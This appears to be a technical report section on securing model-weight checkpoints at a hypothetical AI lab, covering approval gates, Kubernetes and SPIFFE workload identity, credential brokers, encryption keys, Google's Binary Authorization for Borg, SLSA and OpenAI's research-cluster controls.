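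One response is risk-based approval, in which automated rules decide which changes need human review. The argument for it is that a reviewer who sees five requests a day will read them more carefully than one who sees a hundred. GitHub's hold works this way, and Gheist is decent evidence that it can stop a real campaign. But an attacker can study the rules and design a change to look routine, and the events of October 8 suggest that even a well-resourced detector can miss a new version of a known attack.

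The alternative for weights is to require a person to approve every change that affects access to them, whatever its risk score. Such changes are rare compared with ordinary code changes, so reviewing them all takes little time. A mistake that lets someone copy the weights can't be undone. An automated rule that is right 99 percent of the time is therefore not good enough for access to a checkpoint store, though it may be for a website that can reverse a bad release.

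Deciding what counts as a change to weight access is difficult. Changes to the store's permissions obviously count. But a change to the data loader could also be used to steal weights, because the loader runs under the training role. If Marlow applied the strict rule to all the code in the training image, it would be back to 400 careful reviews a day.

Marlow can avoid this by defining the strict category by action. A person must approve each change to who can reach the weights, which image runs near them and where copies can go. For ordinary training code, Marlow still requires one approval, but the reviewer spends more time on riskier changes. A new library or network connection gets a full review, while a corrected comment gets a glance. A malicious change could still look harmless, so Marlow should limit the damage by restricting where the training machines can send data.

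### Which actions need a second person at Marlow

The volumes below are invented, apart from the restarts, which use the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run.

| Action | Second person? | Volume | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a new training run | Yes | 3 a day | The run can read checkpoints |
| Publish a training image | Yes | 1 a day | The image runs under the training role |
| Change a role or permission that leads to the checkpoint store | Yes, from the security team | 5 a month | It can open access to every checkpoint |
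| Change the gates, `launch.yml` or `publish.yml` | Yes, from the security team | 5 a month | It can remove the other approvals |
| Copy weights to a new location | Yes | 2 a month | It creates another copy to guard |
| Merge ordinary training code | Yes, with time set by risk | 400 a day | A full review of each change would take 133 hours |
| Restart an approved run after a failure | No | 8 a day | The image, role and storage are the same |
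| Run tests on an internal branch | No | Hundreds a day | The machines hold no credentials that lead to weights |
| Stop a run or revoke a credential | No | Rare | Delay helps a thief |

Leaving out ordinary code, the actions that need a second person come to between four and five a day. At 15 minutes each, they take a little over an hour, which a small rota of reviewers can manage. (A researcher's request to read a checkpoint needs separate rules, because people's work is less predictable than a pipeline's.)

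Restarts need an exemption from approval, but it has to be narrow. If every restart needed approval, reviewers would get about eight requests a day, many of them at night, and would soon approve them without reading them. But a restart that can change the image or the storage location is effectively a new launch, so the scheduler should compare both with the approved request and require new approval if either differs.

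Publishing is the hardest approval to do well. With one image a day, the reviewer is approving around 400 merged changes at once and can't read them all. The reviewer can still confirm that every change came through the protected branch, that a fresh machine built the image, and that any new libraries have had a full review. A program can do most of this checking, which leaves the reviewer free to look at whatever it flags.

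## SPIFFE and Kubernetes: giving a long training job its own identity

After a reviewer approves a launch, Marlow's training job runs for weeks, and its machines need access to the checkpoint store throughout. But each credential should last only about an hour, in case someone copies it. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,000 processors, which is 2,000 machines at eight processors each. Renewing a one-hour credential on each machine every 30 minutes for 54 days takes more than 5 million renewals.

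People can't approve renewals at that rate, and a thief could copy a stored password and use it to renew the credential just as the job does. With a workload identity, the platform checks facts about the running program, such as its machine and the account it runs under, before issuing each new credential.

### How a Kubernetes job gets its token

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running containers on a cluster of machines. It groups them into pods, sets of one or more containers that share a machine. Every pod has a service account, which is an identity for the programs inside it. Every service account belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes these accounts as lightweight enough to create for a specific task, so Marlow can create one for each training run.

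Suppose the current run is `r17`, its service account is `train-r17` in the `training` namespace, and the cluster uses EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The job gets access to storage in four steps:

1. The kubelet, a Kubernetes program on each machine, requests a token from the API server, which controls the cluster. It puts the token in a file inside the pod.
2. AWS's software library, which is part of the training program, reads the file and sends the token to STS.
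3. STS checks the token as it would check one from GitHub, but with the cluster's public keys, and returns temporary keys for the training role.
4. The kubelet replaces the token before it expires, and the library repeats the exchange when its keys are about to run out.

The trust policy checks the token's subject, which for this run is `system:serviceaccount:training:train-r17`. An engineer's walkthrough, *iam roles for service accounts eks* (2026), shows the same kind of rule for a backup job. The subject names the service account but not the pod, so the policy treats two runs that share an account the same way. Whoever creates a pod also chooses its service account. Marlow therefore has to restrict who can create pods in the `training` namespace, and should run evaluation jobs in a different one.

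The token also has an audience and an expiry time. A token issued for AWS's token service does not work at the cluster's API server, and vice versa. By default, a pod's token for the API server lasts one hour. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the kubelet replaces a token after 80 percent of its life or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. The program has to reread the file to get the new token, and Kubernetes suggests doing so about every five minutes.

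These tokens replaced a much weaker kind. The Kubernetes design proposal for them, *KEP-1205*, points out that a stolen token of the old kind worked for as long as the service account existed.

### When an hour is really a day or a year

Some tokens last much longer than the default lifetime. A sample token in Kubernetes' documentation expires 365 days after it is issued, although it also contains a warning time of about one hour. Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement* explains that older client programs do not reload their tokens, so they lose access to the API server after a year. The long lifetime keeps those programs working, but it also means a stolen token stays usable for longer. A training program rarely needs the API server, so Marlow can tell Kubernetes not to put that token in the pod.

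EKS usually requests a 24-hour lifetime for the separate AWS token. Someone who copies the token can exchange it for new one-hour sessions until it expires, so Marlow should request a shorter lifetime.

Kubernetes has no command for cancelling a token early, so an administrator has to delete the pod. The API server then rejects the token, but a service that checks only the signature and expiry time, as STS appears to, will accept it until it expires. Deleting a pod from a training run may also halt the other machines, which gives Marlow a reason to hesitate when it should act quickly.

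### Credentials that belong to the whole machine

A job can also get access from the machine it runs on. An AWS virtual machine can have its own role, and programs on it get temporary keys for that role from the instance metadata service, which has a fixed local address and requires no password. This is convenient because nobody has to set up an identity for each job.

The trouble starts when jobs share machines. The machine's role must cover everything that any job on it might need:

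machine's permissions = training's permissions ∪ evaluation's permissions ∪ every other job's permissions.

If Marlow's scheduler can place any job on any machine, every machine needs access to every checkpoint that any job might read. A small script that draws graphs would then have the same access as the training run, and the storage log would record only which machine read a checkpoint.

The machine still has its own role even when each job has its own identity. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* explains that an EKS machine needs some privileges to join the cluster and assign network addresses, and that pods usually should not inherit them. To keep pods from reaching the metadata service, it suggests either adding a network rule or requiring version 2 of the service with a hop limit of 1. That limit prevents a reply from travelling the extra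 network step from the machine into a pod.

Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns that requiring version 2 is not enough without the hop limit. The limit doesn't stop pods that use the machine's own network connection, which some training jobs do for speed, so Marlow should keep storage permissions out of the machine's role.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE

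Kubernetes tokens cover only jobs that Kubernetes runs, and many training jobs use Slurm, an open-source scheduler from supercomputing. Malinowski, Mutschelknaus and colleagues (2025) claim in *Slinky* that Slurm manages most AI training workloads. They help develop Slurm, so they are not a neutral source, but NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* also says that most organizations training at large scale have years of investment in Slurm.

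SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying programs on any platform. It gives each program a name written as an address, such as `spiffe://marlow.example/training/r17`. The first part, `marlow.example`, is the trust domain, the group of systems that rely on the same signing authority. SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, has an agent on every machine and a central server that signs identities.

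An administrator first registers the identity with the server, along with the attributes a program must have to receive it. These can include a particular Kubernetes service account, Slurm job or container image identifier. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two stages of proof that follow registration.

In the first, the agent proves which machine it is on:

1. On AWS, the agent fetches a signed document that identifies the virtual machine and sends it to the SPIRE server. Elsewhere, it might use a key in a security chip or a token that works only once.
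2. The server checks the document with AWS and gives the agent an identity of its own.
3. The server sends the agent the registrations for that machine, and no others. The agent then obtains signed identity documents for those programs and keeps them ready.

In the second, the agent works out which program is making a request:

1. The training program connects to the agent through a local socket, a channel that exists only on that machine. It does not present a password.
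2. The agent gets the program's process number from the operating system, and uses it to look up facts such as the user and the service account.
3. If the facts match a registration, the agent hands over the corresponding identity document.

SPIFFE calls this document an SVID, and it comes in two kinds. An X.509 SVID is a certificate with a private key. The program must prove that it holds the key whenever it uses the certificate, so a copy of the certificate alone is useless. A JWT SVID is a bearer token, like GitHub's, and is the kind that AWS's token exchange accepts.

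SPIRE relies on the operating system to report accurately on the programs it runs, so an intruder with full control of a machine could impersonate any program registered there. Avirneni writes that compromised runners "can no longer impersonate privileged identities", but this is true only for identities that the server does not issue to that machine. Marlow should therefore register the training identity only on the training machines. It should also make the registration specific, because one that checks only the namespace would give the identity to every job in that namespace.

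### Default lifetimes

The following defaults come from Kubernetes' documentation and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, with the AWS session from earlier for comparison:

| Credential | Default life | How it is renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes token for the API server | 1 hour (up to a year in practice) | The kubelet replaces it |
| SPIFFE X.509 document | 1 hour | The agent replaces it halfway through its life |
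| SPIFFE JWT document | 5 minutes | The program requests another |
| SPIRE join token, for a new machine | 10 minutes | It works only once |
| SPIRE signing key | 24 hours | The server replaces it |
| AWS role session | 1 hour | The program repeats the exchange |

A thief who exchanges the five-minute JWT before it expires gets an AWS session that lasts an hour, so the JWT is less safe than its short lifetime may suggest.

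### Turning an identity into a narrow token

A SPIFFE identity shows which job is making a request but doesn't give that job access to storage. Marlow could write an AWS trust policy that maps the identity to a role, as it did for GitHub. But the role's permissions would stay the same throughout the run, while the latest checkpoint might change every 40 minutes.

Avirneni's credential broker, which the section on GitHub introduced as an extra check on deployments, can handle this. The job sends the broker its SPIFFE identity and a request. The broker applies a rule of the form

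access granted = f(SPIFFE identity, context, policy),

where the context might include the time, an approval or the job's status. Avirneni's sample policy allows one deployment job to write to one storage location and denies everything else. If the request passes, the broker obtains a temporary credential from the cloud and gives it to the job.

The broker can also prevent malicious code in a job from leaving out AWS session policies. At Marlow, the storage role's trust policy would accept only the broker, which would add a session policy to every credential it issued. Since the broker would be using one role to assume another, AWS would limit each session to an hour.

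Avirneni expects the delay to be negligible for most jobs, but gives no timings. Both this paper and his paper on SPIFFE in pipelines propose designs rather than measure results. He also leaves open how to revoke a credential the broker has already issued.

(SPIRE has an experimental feature named the SPIFFE Broker API, which does a different job. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, it lets an approved program fetch identity documents for other programs. It does not issue cloud tokens.)

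### Who may open a checkpoint at Marlow

Marlow stores each run's checkpoints under its own path, such as `runs/r17/`. The broker issues three kinds of token for them:

| Job | Permission | When the broker issues the token |
|---|---|---|
| Training run `r17` | Write new files under `runs/r17/` | Throughout the run |
| Training run `r17` | Read the run's latest complete checkpoint | After the scheduler records a restart |
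| Evaluation | Read the weights of one named checkpoint | After a request that names the checkpoint |

For an evaluation of the checkpoint from step 48,000, the broker would attach this session policy:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::marlow-checkpoints/runs/r17/step-48000/weights/*"
  }]
}
```

The policy leaves out `s3:ListBucket`, the permission to list files. Tutorials often include it, and a sample policy from the course site KodeKloud permits both reading and listing across a whole storage bucket. Neither of Marlow's jobs needs to list files, because the evaluation request specifies its checkpoint and the broker keeps a record of the latest one. Without a list, a thief has to know or guess which files to steal. Guessing is easy if the folders have names like `step-48000`, so the protection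 that matters is limiting what the token can read.

The evaluation job also doesn't need the optimizer's state. By storing that state in a separate folder, Marlow can keep the job from accessing about 13 of the 15 TB in a full checkpoint. The training job's write token should not allow deletion, and the store should keep earlier versions of any file that a job overwrites. Otherwise, someone who controlled the training job could destroy weeks of work.

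Malicious code in the training job could exploit the restart rule by crashing the run on purpose to get a read token. At the failure rate of Meta's run, the job would restart about eight times a day anyway, so one more restart would not stand out. The code may not need the token, because the weights are already in the memory of the training machines, where the store's permissions don't protect them. Each machine may hold only part of the weights, though.

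These rules therefore mainly protect against other jobs in the cluster. Someone who takes over an evaluation job gets one checkpoint instead of all the checkpoints that the research role described at the start would have opened. This restriction helps less if the checkpoint comes from the last days of the run, because its weights are then close to those of the final model.

### The decryption key as a second gate

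Marlow can encrypt its checkpoints with a key held in AWS's key management service. To read a checkpoint, a program then needs permission to fetch the file and permission to use the key. The program never receives the key itself. The storage service decrypts the file before sending it, so a thief with both permissions gets usable weights.

The second permission adds little if the same administrator grants both. Marlow should keep the key in a separate AWS account that the security team controls. An intruder who took over the storage account could then grant themselves permission to read every file but could not decrypt them. A careless storage policy would also do less damage for the same reason.

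Separate keys for each run would limit the loss further, because permission to use the key for `r17` would not allow decryption of checkpoints from `r16`. The training job may need permission to decrypt even when it only writes checkpoints, since some storage services require it for uploading a large file in parts. Key permissions therefore restrict evaluation jobs and researchers more than the run itself.

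Marlow can also disable the key in an emergency, which soon blocks new reads under every token, including unexpired ones. This partly answers Avirneni's open question about revocation. Disabling the key also prevents the run from saving checkpoints to the store or restarting from one, so the person on call should know that beforehand. Files already downloaded stay readable.

### Why one hour is long enough to steal a model

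The 27-minute figure for copying Marlow's 2 TB of weights at 10 gigabits per second is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ (10 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 1,600 seconds.

| Connection | Time to copy 2 TB | Copies in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 hours 27 minutes | 0.2 |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 2.3 |
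| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 22.5 |

Marlow can't prevent a theft by shortening the session, because any token that lasts long enough for a normal restart also lasts long enough to copy the weights. AWS's 15-minute minimum would be too short for a theft at 10 gigabits per second, but not at 100. The training job needs fast reads because after a failure it has to load the full 15 TB checkpoint, which is more than seven times the size of the weights. Loading that in five minutes takes a combined speed of 400 gigabits per second, and at that speed the weights alone would take 40 seconds.

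A short life has to be combined with a narrow scope and with limits on where the token works. The audience claim is one such limit. Another is a rule on the store that refuses requests from outside Marlow's private network, even if the token is valid. Each measure works against a different thief:

| Thief's position | One-hour life | One-checkpoint scope | Private network only |
|---|---|---|---|
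| Finds an evaluation job's token in last week's log | Stops the theft | Not needed | Not needed |
| Copies a live token to a computer outside Marlow | Leaves enough time | Limits the loss to one checkpoint | Stops the theft |
| Runs code inside the evaluation job | No effect, because the code can renew | Limits the loss to one checkpoint | Does not stop the read |

In the last case, the thief still has to get 2 TB out of the cluster, and only controls on outgoing traffic can prevent that.

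### When the identity service fails

A system that renews credentials thousands of times an hour can fail and stop issuing them. HPE's *Enable Spire XName Validation Error* describes how a formatting mistake in one SPIRE configuration file in its Cray supercomputer software could leave services unable to get tokens. The fix was to delete the faulty settings and load a corrected version.

If SPIRE fails at Marlow, the machines' AWS sessions expire within an hour, and the run can then no longer save checkpoints to the store. It can keep training and save to local disks until SPIRE returns, as long as nothing in the run breaks. The run fails about every three hours, so if access is blocked for one hour, there is a little over a one in four chance that the run fails during that time and has to wait for SPIRE before it can restart from the store.

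Operators have several replies to this problem, and SPIRE supports most of them:

- Running several servers. Agents spread their requests across all the server addresses they find, so one broken server does not stop the rest. This doesn't help if every server loads the same faulty file.
- Making identities last longer. SPIFFE's availability target tells agents to renew early enough to survive an outage of at least 24 hours. But the documents must then last at least 36 hours, and the setting does not cover JWT documents, which are the kind that the AWS exchange uses.
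- Placing brokers close to the jobs and letting a job reuse its credential while it lasts, as Avirneni suggests. A broker beside each job also limits how many jobs one failure affects, though Marlow would have more brokers to maintain.

Recovery can be slow too. By default, SPIFFE's server allows each network address one attempt per second to prove a machine's identity. If 2,000 machines reach the server through a single load balancer and all have to prove their identities again, the last one waits about 33 minutes. Configuring the load balancer to pass on each machine's real address avoids this. If agents lose contact for so long that they no longer recognize the server's keys, the default setting requires Marlow to recover them manually, possibly in the middle of a run.

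None of this seems a good reason to go back to static keys. A lab can rehearse an outage before a run begins. If an outage still delays the run, the delay costs money but the run can usually continue, whereas the lab has no way to take back a stolen copy of the weights.

### A signing authority worth attacking

Anyone who controls SPIRE's signing key can create an identity for any program in the trust domain, including the training run. Kubernetes has the same weakness, because whoever holds the cluster's signing key can produce a valid token for any service account. On EKS, Amazon manages that key and replaces it every 7 days, according to AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts*. A company that runs its own cluster can move the key to an external signing service, a feature that Kubernetes lists as stable in version 1.36.

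SPIRE can keep its signing key on disk, in memory, in AWS's key management service or in Vault, a program for storing secrets. The last two make the key much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the SPIRE server can still use it to sign documents. Replacing the key every 24 hours helps only if the intruder has lost access by then.

An attacker may not need the key, because an administrator who can add a registration can assign the training identity to any program they choose. SPIFFE also describes trusted delegates, which can obtain identities for other programs on the same machine and, by design, can impersonate them. Marlow should add new registrations and new delegates to the list of changes that need its security team's approval. It should also turn on SPIRE's audit log, which is off by default.

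The broker needs the same protection, because it can use the storage role for any checkpoint. Marlow has replaced many moderately dangerous credentials with a few very dangerous ones. That is probably an improvement for a lab that can put the systems that hold them in their own account, with very few administrators. A lab that runs the broker on the same machines as its experiments might be better off without a broker.

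### Clusters in more than one cloud

If Marlow rents a second cluster from another cloud provider, it has to repeat much of this work. Each EKS cluster issues tokens under its own address, as EKS Workshop explains, so even a second cluster on AWS needs its own entry in the trust policies. With SPIRE, a job can have the same name wherever it runs. Two trust domains can also exchange public keys and accept each other's identities, which SPIFFE calls federation.

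Avirneni rates the portability of SPIFFE identities as high and that of OIDC federation as medium. The ratings are his own judgment, but his reasoning is sound. However, only the identity is portable, because each cloud has its own roles, storage permissions and encryption keys, and an administrator must configure each cloud to trust SPIRE.

The network limit also gets harder to maintain. If the second cluster reads checkpoints from the AWS store, Marlow has to make an exception to its rule that only its private network can connect. If Marlow copies the checkpoints to the second cloud instead, it has another store to guard. Marlow would do better to keep each run and its checkpoints in one cloud and send only small test models to the other, unless a single run needs processors from both.

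## Google's Binary Authorization for Borg: access that depends on reviewed code

SPIRE can establish that a program is running on one of Marlow's training machines under the account `train-r17`, but this shows little about what the program does. An engineer with permission to create pods in the `training` namespace could start her own program under that account, and the platform would issue it valid credentials. Shortening each credential's lifetime would not stop her, because the platform would keep renewing them.

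Google runs jobs across its data centers on a system called Borg, which launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). A job can normally use a sensitive identity on Borg only if a trusted system built its program from reviewed code. This check is called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), and Google published a white paper on it in December 2019 (Google, 2019).

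### From a code change to a running job

Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* sets out the process as it stood in May 2024:

1. An engineer proposes a change to the central repository that holds most of Google's code. At least one other engineer must approve it, and so must the owners of the affected system.
2. A build system turns the code into a program, in an isolated environment that the employees who request builds cannot alter.
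3. The build system signs a provenance record. The record lists the source code, the libraries, the build settings and a hash of the finished program, which exposes any later change.
4. An employee submits a job to Borg, specifying the container image, the settings and the service identity that the job will use. Only the people who run a service can start jobs under its identity.
5. Borg's central controller has BAB compare the job with the policy for that identity. If the job passes, the controller issues it a certificate, which it uses to prove its identity to other services. If the job fails, it doesn't start.
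6. At least once a day, BAB checks running jobs against the current policies and notifies the owners of any job that no longer complies.

By default, a policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified place in the repository, which generally means someone has reviewed it. The job's settings must go through the same process, because a setting can be as dangerous as code. For example, changing the output folder of a backup program could send all its data to a thief.

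Changing a policy also takes a reviewed code change, so an employee can't quietly relax the rule before submitting a job.

### What one employee can no longer do

Suppose an employee helps run an email service and is allowed to start jobs under its identity. She writes a private program that copies customers' messages. Without BAB, Borg would give the program a certificate that the mail database would accept. Even though she has permission to start the job, BAB withholds the certificate because no record links the program to submitted code.

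She would have to persuade a colleague to approve the code, and a copy would stay in the repository, where investigators could find it. An outsider who had stolen her credentials would need the same approval. Google counts both cases as insider risk.

Marlow's trust policy for publishing images already does a little of this by accepting only jobs defined in the security team's workflow file. But AWS cannot check what is in the image that the job publishes, whereas a provenance record covers the image itself.

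BAB governs what programs can do, so Google uses it alongside other controls on access to user data. The design is persuasive, but most of the public evidence that it works comes from Google. Google says BAB has reduced insider risk, but its documentation doesn't include the number of jobs refused or thefts prevented.

### Dry runs, enforcement and emergencies

Google didn't block jobs from the start. Lees and Chuvakin describe an initial dry-run mode, which recorded violations but let the jobs run. This revealed existing problems without breaking anything, but the operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects right away, after a brief trial to confirm that they are correct. (The compliance software company Kosli listed audit as a separate BAB mode in 2021. Google's current description has only enforcement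 at launch and continuous verification.)

In an emergency, a developer can override the launch check with a special flag and a written justification. BAB logs the job, with a reference to a snapshot of its code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Google's public Kubernetes version of the system has a similar override, which Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* calls "breakglass".

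An override makes sense when a service used by millions of people is down, but it is riskier for weights, because a thief could finish copying Marlow's model before anyone read the notification. Google's description doesn't mention a second approver. Marlow could let one person override the launch check in an emergency, but require someone from the security team to approve before the job can decrypt a checkpoint.

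### SLSA, the public version

In 2021, Google published a general version of BAB called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). It soon handed the framework to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, according to the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024).

The current specification, version 1.2, has two sets of levels, called tracks. The Build track covers how source code becomes a program, and the Source track covers how the code itself changes. Version 1.0 had dropped the source requirements, and SLSA (2025) brought them back in a fuller form. The table draws on SLSA's *Build* and SLSA's *Source*:

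| Level | Main requirement | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the producer built the program | The producer probably used the right code and process, but a forger could easily fake the record |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Nobody has altered the program since the build |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Tampering during the build would have taken an exploit beyond most attackers |
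| Source 1 | The code is in a version control system | The code is one exact, identifiable version |
| Source 2 | The system keeps an unbroken history and a record of each change | Who changed the code, and when |
| Source 3 | The system enforces the organization's own rules on protected branches | Those rules were in force when the change went in |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | No one person changed the code alone, unless an exception applied |

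A high level on one track doesn't guarantee a high level on the other. If a Marlow engineer builds a program from an unreviewed branch on a Build 3 platform, the program gets a valid record that correctly names the unreviewed branch. The record still has to be checked and rejected, so SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* has the verifier compare each record with expected values for the repository, branch, build steps and parameters. To get roughly what BAB provides, Marlow would need Build 3, Source 4 and a verifier that can refuse a job.

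Build 3 also rules out the kind of persistent build machine that exposed PyTorch.

Source 4 can require extra review at a lab where AI agents write much of the code. It defines a trusted person as a human, so if an agent opens a pull request from its own account, two people have to review it. For Marlow's 400 changes a day, at 20 minutes per review, that would double review time from 133 hours a day to 267. Marlow already treats the engineer who directed the agent as the author, so it can avoid the second review by having her submit the change. SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", but only if no single person can influence its identity or code. An agent that follows one engineer's instructions would be hard to fit into that definition.

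### Releasing the checkpoint key at Marlow

Kubernetes doesn't check provenance when it starts a job. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, explains that Kubernetes will run an image even if someone has swapped it for another. Block added a plugin that verifies an image's signatures and provenance before it can run in the cluster. Marlow could install a similar check.

It should then repeat the check when a job tries to read a checkpoint. Google's policies can also apply at that point. At Marlow, the broker would look up the program's provenance record and allow use of the decryption key only if the record passed.

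The second check protects against an intruder who never starts a job in the cluster. The intruder in the Nx case, for example, copied files straight from storage. At Marlow, files copied that way would stay encrypted as long as only the broker could grant use of the key.

Suppose run `r17` has failed and needs to load its latest checkpoint, while a researcher wants to open the same checkpoint in a notebook:

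| The broker's check | Training program | Researcher's notebook |
|---|---|---|
| A signed record covers all the code that will run | Yes | No, only the notebook software |
| Marlow's own build system made the program | Yes | Only the notebook software |
| The code comes from the main branch of `trainer`, and two people agreed to it | Yes | No, she typed it this morning |
| The settings match the approved launch | Yes | No approved launch exists |
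| Result | May use the key | Refused |

Marlow may have reviewed the notebook software and built it properly, so its image has a perfect record, but the software runs whatever code the researcher types. If the broker checked only the image, every notebook would pass, so Marlow's policy has to exclude any program that runs code from outside its own image.

That can include a training program. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that many training libraries let engineers add code or data to a run already in progress, since restarting is expensive. Even a checkpoint can contain code. A file in Python's pickle format, which is commonly used to save models, can run commands when a program opens it. The white paper recommends replacing pickle with SafeTensors, a safer format.

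It also recommends signing every checkpoint of a long run on shared machines, so that an attacker can't make the run restart from a corrupted one. Google's signing library leaves this off by default because it can cause delays. For Marlow, signing a 15 TB checkpoint every 40 minutes means hashing 6.25 gigabytes per second. If the work is split across 2,000 machines, with each hashing the part it writes, that is about 3 megabytes per second per machine, which looks manageable. Signing only detects changes, though, and doesn't stop a thief from copying a checkpoint.

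### Does Google apply this to training?

Google trains frontier models, so its practice would be a good test of whether provenance checks work for training jobs, but its public documents aren't enough to tell.

Google Cloud requires BAB protection for any identity that can access user data or other sensitive information. Weights ought to qualify, but the page doesn't mention them. Google also makes an exception for work that isn't suited to human review before launch, and the first example given is iterative development of machine learning code. Google uses "alternative controls" for such work but doesn't specify them.

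In April 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Google was adopting signed provenance records for its models. Each record links a model to the service account that trained it. This lets Google detect an insider who alters the weights, but it doesn't prevent anyone from reading them.

According to the white paper, training is harder to cover than ordinary software because a training run is often a series of improvised steps that no single file records. A run also lasts a long time, and its specialized hardware makes it difficult to isolate. The paper lists protecting training from untrusted inputs as an open question for the industry.

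Neither document shows that a training job at Google must pass a provenance check before it can read frontier weights. Google may well have such a check, since both documents are more than two years old and companies don't publish all their defenses. The documents also provide evidence only about Google.

### When research code changes every hour

Google's exception points to the main objection to this approach, that researchers change their code too often for anyone to review it. Suppose Marlow has 60 researchers who each write a new version of an experiment every hour. In an eight-hour day they produce 480 versions. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take 160 hours, which is full-time work for 20 people. The delay may be a bigger problem than the reviewers' time, because researchers need the result of one version before they can write the next. An hour's wait for each review would halve the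 number of experiments.

One reply is to put the weights behind a small, reviewed service. The researcher's notebook runs unreviewed code but never opens a checkpoint. It sends requests to the service, which performs a limited set of operations:

| Request | Allow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a list of prompts | Yes | The output is small compared with the weights |
| Score a checkpoint on a standard test | Yes | The service returns a few numbers |
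| Return the model's internal signals for one input | Yes, with a size limit | Researchers need them, but the volume can be large |
| Return part of the weights | No | Enough parts make a complete copy |
| Run the researcher's own code beside the model | No | The code could read the weights from memory |

The nearest published example is *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype platform that trains models and signs a record of how it did so. Its purpose is to produce trustworthy records rather than to keep weights secret, and the paper presents it as a reference design. Users submit jobs through a restricted interface and can't supply their own scripts, because anyone who could run code on the training machines could falsify the record. As a result, the platform can't support new machine learning frameworks either. Marlow's service would have the same limitation, so it would suit researchers who want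 to measure a model but not those who want to change how it works.

The service also needs a limit on output. If each researcher can receive one gigabyte a day, stealing 2 TB through one account would take at least 2,000 days. Someone who controlled all 60 accounts would need at least 33 days. These limits fail if the service has a flaw that lets a request run code, so Marlow should keep the service small enough for reviewers to read properly.

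The other reply is to give researchers less valuable models and let them experiment freely. Google similarly lets development jobs run with fewer controls if they can't reach sensitive data. A model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of Marlow's main model, and losing it would do much less harm. But some problems appear only at full scale, and a method that works on the small model may fail on the large one. Letting researchers experiment freely also leaves their code exposed, which a competitor might value as much as the small model.

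Marlow would probably need both. Researchers could develop a method on the small model, measure the large one through the service, and submit code for review only when they need to run it on the large model. If one version in 40 needs review, Marlow has 12 reviews a day, which take four hours in total. The hardest remaining case is an engineer trying to fix the main run when something goes wrong at night. She may need to run new code with access to the real weights within minutes, and the two-person override suits that better than a queue of reviews.

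### Harmful code with a valid record

Provenance establishes where code came from, not whether it is safe. If two Marlow engineers agree to add code that leaks weights, the program still gets a valid record and permission to use the key. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, an early draft, puts both this kind of collusion and cases where an author tricks a reviewer outside the framework's scope. Trickery is probably more likely than collusion at a lab where reviewers face hundreds of changes a day.

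Third-party libraries are a larger gap. Google acknowledges that it often can't review every change to them as it reviews changes to its own code. In SLSA, a program's level doesn't depend on the levels of its libraries, so a Build 3 program can contain a library that has no provenance. SLSA's *Current activities* includes work on a track for dependencies. For now, a malicious library in Marlow's approved training image would pass every check in the table above.

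*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records that link a model file's hash to its training data, code, library versions, settings and hardware. Once someone discovered the bad library version, Marlow could search records like these for every checkpoint made with it, instead of suspecting all of them.

Attackers can also exploit exceptions to the review rule. SLSA describes a project that requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, which it identifies by the file ending `.md`. An attacker can avoid the second review by naming a malicious program `help.md`. Marlow's plan to give routine changes only a glance has the same weakness. Marlow should also add changes to what the broker accepts to its list of actions that need a second person.

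An attacker may also exploit a bug in the reviewed code without changing it. If the training program mishandles a malformed data file, the attacker could use such a file to take control of the program after launch, when it already has access to the weights. BAB's daily check might not detect this, because it compares the job with its policy, and the approved image would still match its record.

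## OpenAI's research clusters: expiring access and restricted pipelines

OpenAI's researchers, like Google's, need to use model weights while constantly changing their code. Google exempts iterative machine learning work from its usual review and doesn't publish what it does instead. OpenAI has published more about its approach. Its employees have to request sensitive access, which expires unless it is renewed.

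OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* described this arrangement as it stood in June 2024. OpenAI has since rebuilt parts of what the post covered.

### The design in 2024

The research clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure and used Kubernetes to manage jobs. Staff signed in through Entra ID, which can check a login more strictly if it looks risky. Kubernetes' role-based access control determined what each person or program could do. An admission controller, which inspects a job before it starts, limited the job's network access and its control over the machine it ran on. OpenAI ran some riskier tasks in gVisor, which puts an extra barrier between a container and the machine underneath.

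OpenAI stored passwords and keys in key management services, which released them only to authorized people and programs. OpenAI did not explain how a training job proved its identity, the problem that SPIFFE addresses.

The storage that held weights was reachable over private links, which give a cloud resource an address inside the customer's own network so that requests to it don't cross the public internet. A thief who copied a storage credential to a computer outside that network would therefore have had no route to the files. Each request also needed permission from Azure.

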